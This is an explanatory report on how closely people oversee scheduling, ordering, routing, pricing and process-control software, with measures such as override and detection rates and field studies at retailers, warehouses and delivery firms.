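# How Much Oversight Industrial Optimization Systems Receive, and Why Operators Stop Checking

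## What counts as oversight of an optimization system, and how is it measured?

An optimization system is software that computes the schedule, order, route, price or control setting that scores best by some stated measure, such as cost, waste or late deliveries. Factories, warehouses, shops and process plants run such software every day, usually with a person in charge of it. One planner may rework the schedule every morning while another accepts it unchanged, and either could be doing the job well, depending on how good the schedule was.

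Four kinds of system recur in the research. A staff scheduler forecasts how many customers a shop will have each hour and assigns shifts to match. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) examines one such scheduler, an AI tool whose output store managers can override. A production scheduler assigns jobs to machines. A stock-ordering system compares shelf stock with expected sales and proposes an order, such as 48 cases of milk for Thursday. A route planner works out which van should make each of the day's deliveries, and in what order, to save time or fuel.

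In a refinery or chemical works, many temperatures, pressures and flows affect one another, so turning up one heater disturbs several other readings. Model predictive control is software that controls a plant by using a model of it to plan many settings together. It forecasts how the plant will respond, picks the cheapest moves that keep every reading within limits set by people, makes the first of them, and then calculates again. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) describes it as a form of automatic control that can run large sections of a process.

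Some optimization systems only recommend actions, while others act unless someone stops them. Those that leave the decision to a person are called decision support systems. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) describes one at the fashion chain Zara that suggests clearance prices to managers. Whether a system only recommends depends more on how a workplace uses it than on the software, so the same product may need an operator's approval at one plant and run automatically at another. According to *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, plants rarely let commercial predictive-control packages run fully automatically, and operators check the output and put it into effect themselves.

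### What the person is there to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when they judge that its risks call for it. The paper assesses oversight's effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) has a similar definition and adds that the person must be able to evaluate the system's decisions. Neither definition counts merely sitting at the screen as oversight.

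A person can oversee an optimization system by approving each decision before it takes effect, monitoring the system while it acts by itself, or auditing its decisions afterwards. These roles differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a store manager must approve every order, ignoring the screen delays the delivery, so it is quickest to click "yes". The approval prompts that AI agents show before they act have the same structure. If an operator monitoring a plant controller does nothing, the controller's actions go ahead. If an auditor does nothing, there is no immediate effect, but a fault may continue for months.

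The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential, because the person can still act before a decision takes effect. Auditors often review only a sample, so they may miss some errors entirely and find others only after the harm has happened. This argument is fair where the harm is hard to undo, but weaker for a stock-ordering system whose forecasts run a few percent too high. No single order looks odd, so an auditor with three months of data will see the drift long before a manager who approves orders one at a time. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by separating real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people watch aggregate results and then recalibrate or redesign the system. One person can do both, as when a manager corrects an order and also reports the pattern to head office.

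An operator's actual role can also differ from the one on paper. The EDPS argues that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes at length. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. An operator can't work out the best routes for forty vans in their head, for example, so they can only judge whether the system's answer looks acceptable.

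### The usual measures

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations or actions that people change or reject. Adherence is the remainder, so an override rate of 3% means adherence of 97%.

Even this simple count depends on what qualifies as a change. The Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes a study of store managers working with an automatic replenishment system. Some put off an order that the system recommended, some ordered when it recommended nothing, and some ordered when advised to but increased the quantity. A company that logs only outright rejections would miss the last group. If the system recommends 48 cases, ordering 50 is a much smaller change than ordering 90, but each counts as one change. More generally, Lee and See write in *Trust in automation* that treating reliance on automation as on or off is a simplification, because reliance comes in degrees.

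For a controller that acts by itself, the common measure is uptime, the share of time that it is switched on, which engineers call the service factor. In a guide for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020), Brian Sullivan calculates it for ordinary control loops from a week of one-minute readings, 10,080 in all. Each minute scores 1 if the controller was on automatic and its output was in use, and 0 if it was on manual, or nominally on automatic while the equipment below it was not using its output. The service factor is the average of these scores. Sullivan rates a service factor under 50% as poor and one over 90% as good.

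Allan Kern writes in Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls* that advanced controllers commonly stay on while performing badly, so a high service factor does not show that they are doing their job. Kern is a consultant who holds patents on rival control methods, so he has a reason to find fault, but his logic is hard to dispute. An operator can clamp a controller, narrowing its permitted range until it can hardly act, and the log will still list it as on. Kern would rather count how often operators change a target, an output or a mode, which the console already records. This count is closer to an override rate and has the same weakness, because operators sometimes change a target to hurry along a controller that they could have left alone, as Sullivan notes.

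The detection rate is the share of a system's wrong recommendations that human reviewers catch. It is the only one of these measures based on errors, and its denominator includes errors that nobody noticed.

Researchers use the term automation complacency when people monitor an automated system less than its risks warrant and so miss its failures. For example, a dispatcher might stop watching the route planner's screen and miss a frozen traffic feed. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing other evidence, as when a dispatcher has a road-closure notice on the desk but sends the van down that road because the planner recommended it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both.

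Neither term fits a reviewer who looks carefully and still misses an error. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the person notice it and interpret it correctly. If the ordering screen never shows that a supplier is on strike, for example, a manager who approves the order has not been complacent.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as relying on automation too much, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it, which they traced most often to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Applying either term requires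 judging how well the machine works, since switching off a controller that works badly is good judgment.

### Three reviewers

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. Reviewer A rejects exactly those 30. Reviewer B has stopped reading and rejects 30 at random, about one of which will be wrong, since 3% of all recommendations are. Reviewer C is suspicious by nature and rejects 150, including 24 of the wrong ones.

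| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations caught | Detection rate | Good recommendations discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 30 of 30 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 3% | about 1 of 30 | about 3% | about 29 |
| C | 15% | 24 of 30 | 80% | 126 |

A manager who sees only the override log cannot tell A from B, and will probably question C. B is by far the worst of them, because B accepts about 29 wrong recommendations and rejects about 29 good ones in the same shift. The first error is misuse and the second is disuse.

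Compared with accepting every recommendation, C stops 24 errors but discards 126 good recommendations. If C always replaces a wrong recommendation with a right one, C is worth having only when an error costs more than about five times as much as a discarded good recommendation (126 ÷ 24 = 5.25). That may well be true for a setting that could ruin a batch of chemicals, but it probably isn't for tinned tomatoes.

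Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such cases with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, meaning how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, meaning how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. The standard index of sensitivity is

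d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the detection rate, the false-alarm rate is the share of good recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. B's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 3%, so d′ is zero: B has no ability to tell right from wrong, or is not using it. C has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 13% (126 of 970), which gives a d′ of about 2.

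A colleague might have exactly C's sensitivity but dislike making a fuss and reject only 1% of good recommendations. On the standard assumptions, this colleague would catch 36% of the errors, about 11 of the 30, and override about 2% of all recommendations. C overrides 15% with the same skill, so the override rate is a poor guide to skill. It is almost as poor a guide to the system's quality. If an upgrade cut the errors from 30 to 3 and C's habits stayed the same, C would still reject about 132 recommendations in every 1,000.

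When a system's error rate is known, the override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers could have caught. Reviewers catch an error only by rejecting a recommendation, so that share cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, an override rate of 5%. If VioGén were wrong 20% of the time, the officers could have caught at most a quarter of its errors. If it were wrong 5% of the time, they might have caught all of them, or none. The EDPS says only that the figure raises questions about whether the officers exercised independent judgment, and the figure supports little more than that. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection and correction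 rates together with the reasons given and the time spent, and warns that a high correction rate does not in itself mean good oversight.

### What companies log, and what they would have to find out

Companies tend to log what their software already records: acceptances, changes, how long the system is switched on, and perhaps the seconds between opening a recommendation and approving it. Official guidance has a similar emphasis. *Human review*, audit guidance from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them and to test the system's accuracy on a sample. It lists testing the reviewers themselves, by giving them deliberately misleading information, only as an option to consider.

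Records of a reviewer's activity can overstate how well they catch problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible sign of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, and many had run checks that were too generic to expose the fault. The researchers therefore separate perceived oversight (how vigilant people feel), behavioural oversight (what they visibly do) and effective oversight (whether they find the problem). They could measure effective oversight only because they had arranged the defects and knew where they were. Because this was a laboratory study of programming, its error rates are weak evidence about warehouses.

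An ordinary employer does not know what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers catch. To calculate this detection rate, someone other than the reviewer must establish which recommendations were wrong, including those the reviewer approved. Sales records sometimes help. If a shop orders 60 cases against a recommendation of 48 and sells 45, then 48 would have been enough. If it sells all 60, nobody knows how many more it could have sold. The task is harder in a process plant because, as Control Engineering explains, so many influences act on the same readings that engineers can hardly isolate the controller's contribution during normal running. Someone must also decide what counts as wrong before errors can be counted. An order can be the best choice on the information available and still turn out badly, and a schedule can minimise labour cost as instructed while leaving the only trained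 forklift driver off the shift.

When errors are rare, an auditor has to re-examine many recommendations to find them. Reviewer C accepted 850 recommendations, of which 6 were wrong. An auditor who carefully re-examines 100 of the 850 has a 47% chance of finding no errors. The same audit of Reviewer A, who made no errors, would also find none.

Airports avoid the problem with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. The software inserts realistic but fictional threats at unpredictable intervals into the X-ray images that security staff screen, and immediately shows the staff whether they caught them. Because the software records which threats it inserted, it can calculate the share that staff detect. That rate applies to real threats only to the extent that the planted ones resemble them. A warehouse could insert false lines into its order recommendations in the same way, if it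 could reliably remove them before anyone loaded the lorry.

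## How often do people change what scheduling, ordering and logistics software recommends?

Override rates in shops, warehouses and delivery firms range from about 6% of packages at Alibaba to more than 80% of recommendations at one electronics retailer. Much of that range comes from researchers counting different things.

### Orders and prices

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* analyses 12 weeks of ordering decisions in three stores of an upmarket European chain that had used its automatic ordering system for more than three years. The decisions covered two product groups, packaged meat and non-frozen ready meals. In each store, one designated person for each group confirmed or changed the orders the system proposed. The data contain 20,787 decisions, each about one product in one store on one day.

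Staff ordered less than the system proposed in 1,780 cases, or 8.6% of all decisions, but in nearly half of all decisions the system had proposed nothing, so there was nothing to cut. Of the 11,343 actual proposals, staff cut 15.7% and raised another 5.6%, an override rate of 21.3%. This rate excludes any orders that staff placed when the system had proposed none, as the store managers in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) tended to do. A year later, in two other stores of the European chain, staff cut 842 of 3,901 proposals, or 21.6%, about six percentage points more than in the first sample, although the ordering system was the same.

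An earlier supermarket study, *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010), used orders, shipments and till records for 19,417 item–store combinations in five stores. Each combination is one product in one store and can generate many orders, so 19,417 is not a count of decisions. The main finding was that managers consistently brought orders forward from busy days to quiet ones. These changes are hard to count because a manager who orders on Tuesday what the system would have ordered on Friday departs from the recommendations for both days with one decision.

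*Understanding Supply Chain Replenishment Decisions* covers far more decisions, over 300,000, made by 60 managers who could override their retailer's automatic ordering system. The published abstract doesn't include an override rate. Each manager made about 5,000 decisions on average over "several months", or nearly 50 every working day if that means five months.

Software in Sierra Leone recommended how much of each medicine to allocate to each health facility, and district pharmaceutical managers could override it. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) compares the recommendations with what managers in five districts allocated in the second quarter of 2023. The average gap in normalised quantities ranged from 0.000 in Tonkolili to 0.109 in Pujehun, and the researchers describe compliance as generally very high. The gap measures the size of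 the changes, not how often managers made them, so Pujehun's could come from small changes to every allocation or large changes to a few.

The most complete record of people rejecting recommended prices comes from the fashion chain Zara. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) covers seven clearance sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013, with 374,366 observations of women's clothing prices. One manager in each country sets the prices, usually every week, and the software recommends a price for each category (a set of similar products sold at the same price). The researchers counted any difference between the recommended and final prices as a deviation.

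In winter 2010, managers departed from the software's recommended price in 39.0% of cases in the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 53.6% of cases in the 22 franchise countries. Both groups priced below the recommendation more often than above it, and franchise managers priced below it in 38.5% of all cases. Often the software recommended leaving a price unchanged and the manager cut it anyway. Across all the countries, the median recommended markdown that season was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was 19.9%.

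Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a case from the retail researchers Fisher and Raman in which a consumer-electronics company gave its own experts a system for managing stock. After a year, the experts were overriding its recommendations more than 80% of the time. Amazon warehouse managers have also resisted the company's staffing software, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

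### Packing, vending machines and production plans

The lowest rate comes from warehouse packing. Alibaba's software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what sequence. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box.

The researchers then trained a model to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and redesigned the algorithm to adjust its instructions for those "targeted packages" in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. Workers switched to a larger box for 29.5% of targeted packages under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one, and average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that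 the redesign caused the change. Workers overrode the software less often because its instructions moved closer to what they would do anyway, but they still switched boxes about four-fifths as often as under the old algorithm.

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2019) reports a field experiment at a beverage company in the Tokyo area, where following the software's advice meant extra work. Each week, the algorithm chose the drinks for each vending machine, then used the sales to update its estimates, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The algorithm raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because workers on average did not follow its advice.

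Part of the trouble may be that the algorithm was experimenting with the range of drinks. An experiment can be worth running for the data even when it looks like a bad choice that week, but a worker who expects a new drink to sell poorly has little reason to stock it just to collect that data.

Factory planners also set recommendations aside. Many factories use material requirements planning (MRP), software that works back from customers' orders to decide which parts to make or buy and when. Fransoo and Wiers (2008), in *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, compared planners' decisions with the system's proposals and found that planners neglected the proposals "systematically and largely". The researchers chose a setting in which the system's model represented the factory adequately, which weakens the usual explanation that planners ignore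 software because it is crude.

### Delivery routes

Drivers receive a planned sequence of stops but can usually deliver in whatever order they like. *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018) examined a year of records from a large soft-drink company, covering 55,525 routes with an average of 13.5 stops each. Drivers departed from the planned sequence on 75.1% of routes overall, with rates of 79.8% in the United States and 45.8% in Mexico.

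That headline figure may be somewhat high. Li and Phillips removed the records for months in which a depot reported no deviations, because they thought those records were probably inaccurate. If some of those drivers really had followed every plan, the true rate is lower.

In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025) used more recent data, six months of Shanghai delivery records released by the logistics company Cainiao. For each delivery, they calculated the fastest route through the courier's remaining stops and checked whether the courier went to the first stop on that route. Couriers did so 47% of the time, across 54,390 routes of 3 to 19 stops.

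The paper calls this adherence, but the researchers did not know what navigation software the couriers had. The 47% is the share of choices that matched an optimum the researchers computed afterwards. The couriers never saw that optimum and so could not have overridden it, which makes the figure better evidence of how people choose routes than of how they treat advice.

*Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (Konovalenko and Iversen, 2024) presents a public dataset that would support a more direct count. It pairs the sequence a logistics company's software planned with the one each driver followed, in two countries.

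### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Setting | What counted as a deviation | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European supermarkets, *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* | Order below the proposal | 20,787 decisions, including those with no proposal | 8.6% |
| The same stores | Order below the proposal | 11,343 proposals | 15.7% |
| The same stores | Order below or above the proposal | 11,343 proposals | 21.3% |
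| Zara's own stores, winter 2010, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca | Any other price | Price decisions in 34 countries | 39.0% |
| Zara franchises, winter 2010 | Any other price | Price decisions in 22 countries | 53.6% |
| Alibaba warehouses, Sun and colleagues | Any departure from the packing instructions | All packages | 5.8% |
| Alibaba, old algorithm | Switch to a larger box | Packages that a model flagged as likely to be switched | 29.5% |
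| Soft-drink deliveries, Li and Phillips | Departure from the planned sequence | 55,525 routes | 75.1% |
| Shanghai couriers, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul | Next stop differs from a computed optimum | Choices of next stop on 54,390 routes | 53% |

The override rate in the soft-drink data depends on whether the analyst counts routes or the segments between stops. Drivers deviated on 75.1% of routes, but a route counts as a deviation however little of it the driver changed. On the routes that did deviate, drivers departed from the plan on 55.3% of segments. If those routes were about as long as the rest, drivers changed roughly 42% of all segments (0.751 × 0.553). Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite the 75% as a share of deliveries, though it is a share of routes.

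The studies also set different thresholds for what counts as a deviation. A Zara manager deviates by changing a price by a few cents, while a packer deviates by taking a larger box, which is a visible physical change. The samples differ too, since Alibaba's 29.5% covers only packages that a model had flagged as likely to cause trouble, and Zara's figures come from early in a rollout that was going worse than the company had hoped. A pooled average would mostly reflect which companies gave researchers access, and companies probably have more reason to do that when people are ignoring their software.

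The table also omits how often each system was wrong, so it cannot show whether any of these rates is too high or too low.

### Why people change recommendations

Some people change the software's recommendations because it leaves out something that matters. Van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the supermarket managers were allowing for the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves, both of which the ordering system ignored. It is easier to find someone to unpack a delivery on a quiet day. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' behaviour and adjusted the orders automatically. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers did, with similar average stock.

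Drivers also have local knowledge, such as where they can park, when a road jams and which stops go well together, according to *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), which describes an entry in a routing competition based on Amazon deliveries. The competition scored teams on how closely their routes matched the sequences that van drivers had followed, rather than on how short the routes were. The scoring used 3,072 routes that the teams had not seen. Teams therefore had reason to learn from drivers' departures from the plan.

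Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation from an algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker has a better solution because they know something the algorithm does not. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction precisely. For example, a packer may find that a bulky item cannot go in as planned, which the software had no way to know. Another packer may use a bigger box because the items would fit in the smaller one only at exactly the right angles. The log entry is the same in both cases.

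Workers sometimes ignore sound recommendations because following them takes extra effort. In the vending-machine experiment summarized in HKUST (2022), workers gave the extra work as their main reason for ignoring the algorithm's advice, and high performers were more likely to ignore it. When the researchers asked workers to predict the sales of new products and built those predictions into the algorithm's starting estimates, some workers began to follow the advice, and high performers became more willing than others to do so. HKUST describes the change as slight.

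When Zara's managers deviated from the software's recommended prices, it was often because they were still applying their old rule. Before the software arrived, they had a weekly report showing how long each category's stock would last at the current rate of sale, and they cut the price if the stock looked likely to outlast the clearance period. The new software maximised revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold, but its screen still displayed the old stock figures prominently. For each extra week that the stock would last, the probability of a deviation rose by about 0.9 percentage points in countries where Zara owned its stores and 1.0 in franchise countries.

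When managers deviated from the software's recommendations, they also typically ended up with one fewer category in a product group than it recommended, which reduced their workload. Zara's rules do not allow a clearance price to rise, and once two categories share a price they must move together for the rest of the sale. A manager who cuts the €19.95 tops to €14.95, the price of another category, therefore has one fewer price to set each week. The winter 2010 sale started with more than 200 categories.

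Supermarket staff also misread their own sales figures. Suppose a shop sells 10 ready meals and runs out by lunchtime. Ordering software usually allows for the lost sales by projecting the morning's rate over the rest of the day, so it might propose 16, which looks excessive to someone who remembers selling 10. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* calls this censorship bias, because the empty shelf hides part of the demand. Staff cut 20.7% of proposals when the product had run out in the previous week and 14.6% when it had not. After controls for other influences, such as the size of the proposal, a recent stockout raised the probability of a cut by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 8.6% of all decisions. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a familiar number, had a larger effect, with staff more likely to cut a proposal that was large compared with their recent orders.

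Badly designed pay is a less convincing explanation in these cases. Zara's managers earned more when they brought in more revenue, which is what the software maximised. The supermarket staff had a fixed salary and a bonus that depended on the store's annual profit, and the vending-machine workers had incentives to raise sales. All of them still departed from the recommendations. But such pay does not cover everything workers care about. A vending-machine worker who gains a little from higher sales may still prefer not to restock half the machine.

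Evidence is mixed on whether people override software more when the problem is bigger. Fransoo and Wiers found that planners neglected the system more when planning was more complex. In countries where Zara owns its stores, each additional category in a product group raised the probability of a deviation by 2.6 percentage points. This is discouraging, because software has its greatest advantage over people on large problems. But among franchise managers, each additional category lowered the probability by 1.5 points, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that own-store managers, who worked together at headquarters in Spain, may have felt a need to prove themselves to their colleagues when the work grew harder. Franchise managers, who worked separately, could leave the problem to the software without anyone noticing.

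Part of the apparent link between complexity and overriding in the delivery studies comes from the number of stops. Li and Phillips found more deviations on routes with more customers, but those routes also have more places to deviate. In Shanghai, couriers matched the computed next stop 65% of the time with two packages left and less than 30% of the time with 14 or more. Random choice would match it 50% of the time with two packages left but only 7% of the time with 14, so couriers did better relative to chance when they had more packages left.

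The Shanghai couriers departed from the fastest route mainly because they preferred the nearest stop, even when a longer drive now would save time later. The researchers estimated that couriers no longer preferred the computed best stop once it was about 37% further away than an alternative, in both distance and time. Experience made almost no difference to how often couriers matched the optimum.

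### What clearer feedback changed at Zara

In summer 2011, Zara tried to weaken managers' old habits by adding a revenue score to the screen. The score was clearance revenue so far divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. Adding it made no significant difference to how often managers followed the recommendations.

A year later Zara added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year, for the same group of products. A score of 61 is hard to interpret by itself, but a manager who sees that it was 66 a year earlier knows that sales are going badly. Adherence in franchise countries had been 46.4% in winter 2010. After this change it rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to own-store countries, which brought the franchises roughly level with Zara's own stores.

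Zara changed the screen everywhere at once, so no randomly chosen group kept the old one. The researchers used own-store countries as the comparison. Managers there had helped develop the software's screens, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* reports that they had begun to consider the revenue score before it appeared on screen. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, since something else could have affected franchises in 2012. The result is unlikely to come from managers simply being reminded that the software existed, because the first change to the screen would have reminded them just as well.

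Franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their adherence by 15.3 percentage points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this would probably have happened even if the screen had not changed, because unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average. The average rise across all franchises is more reliable because it does not depend on sorting managers by their earlier adherence.

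### What an accepted recommendation shows

These figures, like the override logs of the three imaginary reviewers, do not show whether anyone examined a recommendation before accepting it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca note that when a manager confirms the recommended price, their data do not show whether the manager already had that price in mind or gave up a different one after seeing the recommendation. The manager may also have had no price in mind and accepted the recommendation without considering it.

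This limits what we can conclude about oversight from the improvement at Zara. Adherence could have risen by 9.5 points because managers now understood what the software was maximising and agreed with it, or because they had stopped challenging it. Either explanation may also apply to the franchise managers who deviated less when they had more prices to set.

Overrides are a little more informative, because a person who changes an order from 16 to 10 has at least looked at it. But some Zara managers may have applied their old rule to the stock figures without considering why the software recommended something else.

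Acceptance is also better evidence that a recommendation works in some jobs than in others. A packer who uses the recommended box finds out within a minute whether the items fit, and a driver who follows the planned sequence finds out whether the road is open. Doing the work shows whether the instruction is feasible, though not whether it is the best one. Confirming an order for ready meals provides no such test. At the European supermarket chain, the goods arrived two to four days later, and only then could anyone see whether there were too many.

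## Do human overrides make the results better or worse?

Overrides can improve results because people sometimes have information the software lacks, such as that a street festival will bring crowds on Saturday or that the packing machine has broken down. Economists call this private information. But overrides can also make results worse, because people can be optimistic, rushed or swayed by their own interests. A buyer who chose a product may not want to drop it, and a planner with 200 forecasts to approve before lunch will probably not think hard about the last 50.

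A study can show whether overrides help or hurt only if it estimates what would have happened without them. Comparing results where people changed the recommendation with results where they left it alone isn't enough, because people choose where to step in. If managers mostly override the software on difficult products, those products may sell badly even if the overrides increased sales.

The best way to test whether overrides help is to let people propose them as usual and then decide at random which ones take effect. Demand forecasts are easier to test, because a company can save both the software's forecast and the planner's revision and compare them with actual sales. This works as long as the forecast itself has little effect on sales. A low forecast that led to empty shelves, for example, would reduce them.

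### Experiments that blocked overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report a randomized test at an American retailer of replacement car parts, whose head-office buyers decide what affiliated stores across the country stock. The retailer built a tool that used local car registrations, weather and each product's history to forecast demand at each store, and flagged underperforming products for removal. Buyers rejected more than half of the flags, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

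Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, but they raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The losses came from mature and declining products, which make up the vast majority of car parts.

A new part has no sales history for software to learn from, but buyers can ask the manufacturer about it. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, and dealerships buy directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturer therefore sees early demand that doesn't appear in the retailer's records. In interviews, buyers said they talked to suppliers all the time. The interviews don't prove that these conversations produced the 23% gain, but the explanation fits the pattern well. Pride alone would not easily explain why buyers made money on new products when they rejected the flags.

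*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two much shorter experiments on prices at the fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four authors worked. Each week an algorithm chooses a discount for every product in every country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can then deepen the discount but not reduce it. They propose the same discount for all countries, which saves work but ignores differences in demand. During the study period, these overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

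Zalando designed the pilot to put little money at risk. Its software predicted the profit margin under the manager's price and under the algorithm's price. The researchers ranked the overrides by the difference and included only the worse half. For 15 days they blocked a random selection of these overrides in 12 countries, without telling the category managers. The sample had 32,897 products.

Blocking the overrides raised prices by about a third and cut sales by 65%, yet profit rose by 237%. That percentage makes the gain look larger than it was because profit started from a small base. When the researchers split the sample by predicted quality, one of the two groups was losing money under the managers' discounts. The benefit of blocking was 58% smaller for the better-ranked overrides than for the worse-ranked ones.

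The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and this time Zalando blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Revenue fell by 38% on the products that managers had tried to discount. Profit fell by an estimated 12.7%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%. Blocking the half of the overrides with higher predicted quality reduced profit by 32%, while blocking the other half raised it by 10.5%, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

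Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should block the overrides its software predicts will do badly and allow the rest. Their results support this as a way to raise short-term profit, but are weaker evidence that category managers have private information about fashion. The overrides were ranked using Zalando's own forecasts, so the company's software could already predict, to some extent, which ones would do well. The researchers say the algorithm didn't choose those prices itself because it works within safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, which managers can exceed. Some of the managers' contribution may therefore have been to set prices the software would have chosen under looser limits.

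The experiments also ended too early to show what the unsold clothes would later sell for. Managers often discount to clear excess stock, and two weeks of profit is a poor measure of whether those discounts were wise.

### Forecasts before and after people adjust them

Planners at many companies start from a statistical forecast of demand and then change it, usually in a meeting with colleagues from sales and production. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the sales that followed from three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household cleaning products) and a retailer. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at the manufacturers. Large changes tended to help more, small ones often made forecasts worse, and raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it.

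*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the research by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, gives detailed figures for the absolute percentage error, which is the gap between forecast and sales as a share of sales. For example, a forecast of 600 when the company sells 500 has an error of 20%. The averages below leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

| Adjustment | Average error, software | Average error, after adjustment | Median error, software | Median error, after adjustment |
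|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly, but the average error rose by more than ten points because a minority of very bad adjustments outweighed many modest improvements. Whether these adjustments appear to help therefore depends on which measure is used.

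The retailer's figures look dreadful partly because its forecasters often weren't predicting sales. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) explains that they were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. If the software predicted sales of 500, a forecaster might enter 550 to avoid running out. Scoring 550 as a sales prediction counts deliberate caution as an error. The practice was still risky, because the company called the number a forecast and other managers could easily mistake it for a prediction of sales.

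Planners also judged the direction of a change better when the change was large. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median amount, sales exceeded the software's forecast 74% of the time, against 55% for smaller increases. For the retailer's smaller increases, the figure was 36%, worse than chance. Fildes and Goodwin think people make large changes only with a good reason, because senior managers will notice if they go wrong. Many small changes looked to them like a way for forecasters to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire and approve the later ones with little scrutiny.

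The researchers mainly blame optimism for the bad upward adjustments. Colleagues in sales and marketing are enthusiastic about a promotion, and the forecaster goes along with them. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had allowed only downward adjustments, those would have cut the average error by more than 20 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for all adjustments together. But the larger figure covers only the forecasts that planners adjusted downward. Averaged over all adjusted forecasts, a ban on upward adjustments would have cut the error by about 9 points, which is still a large improvement, although few companies could ban them entirely.

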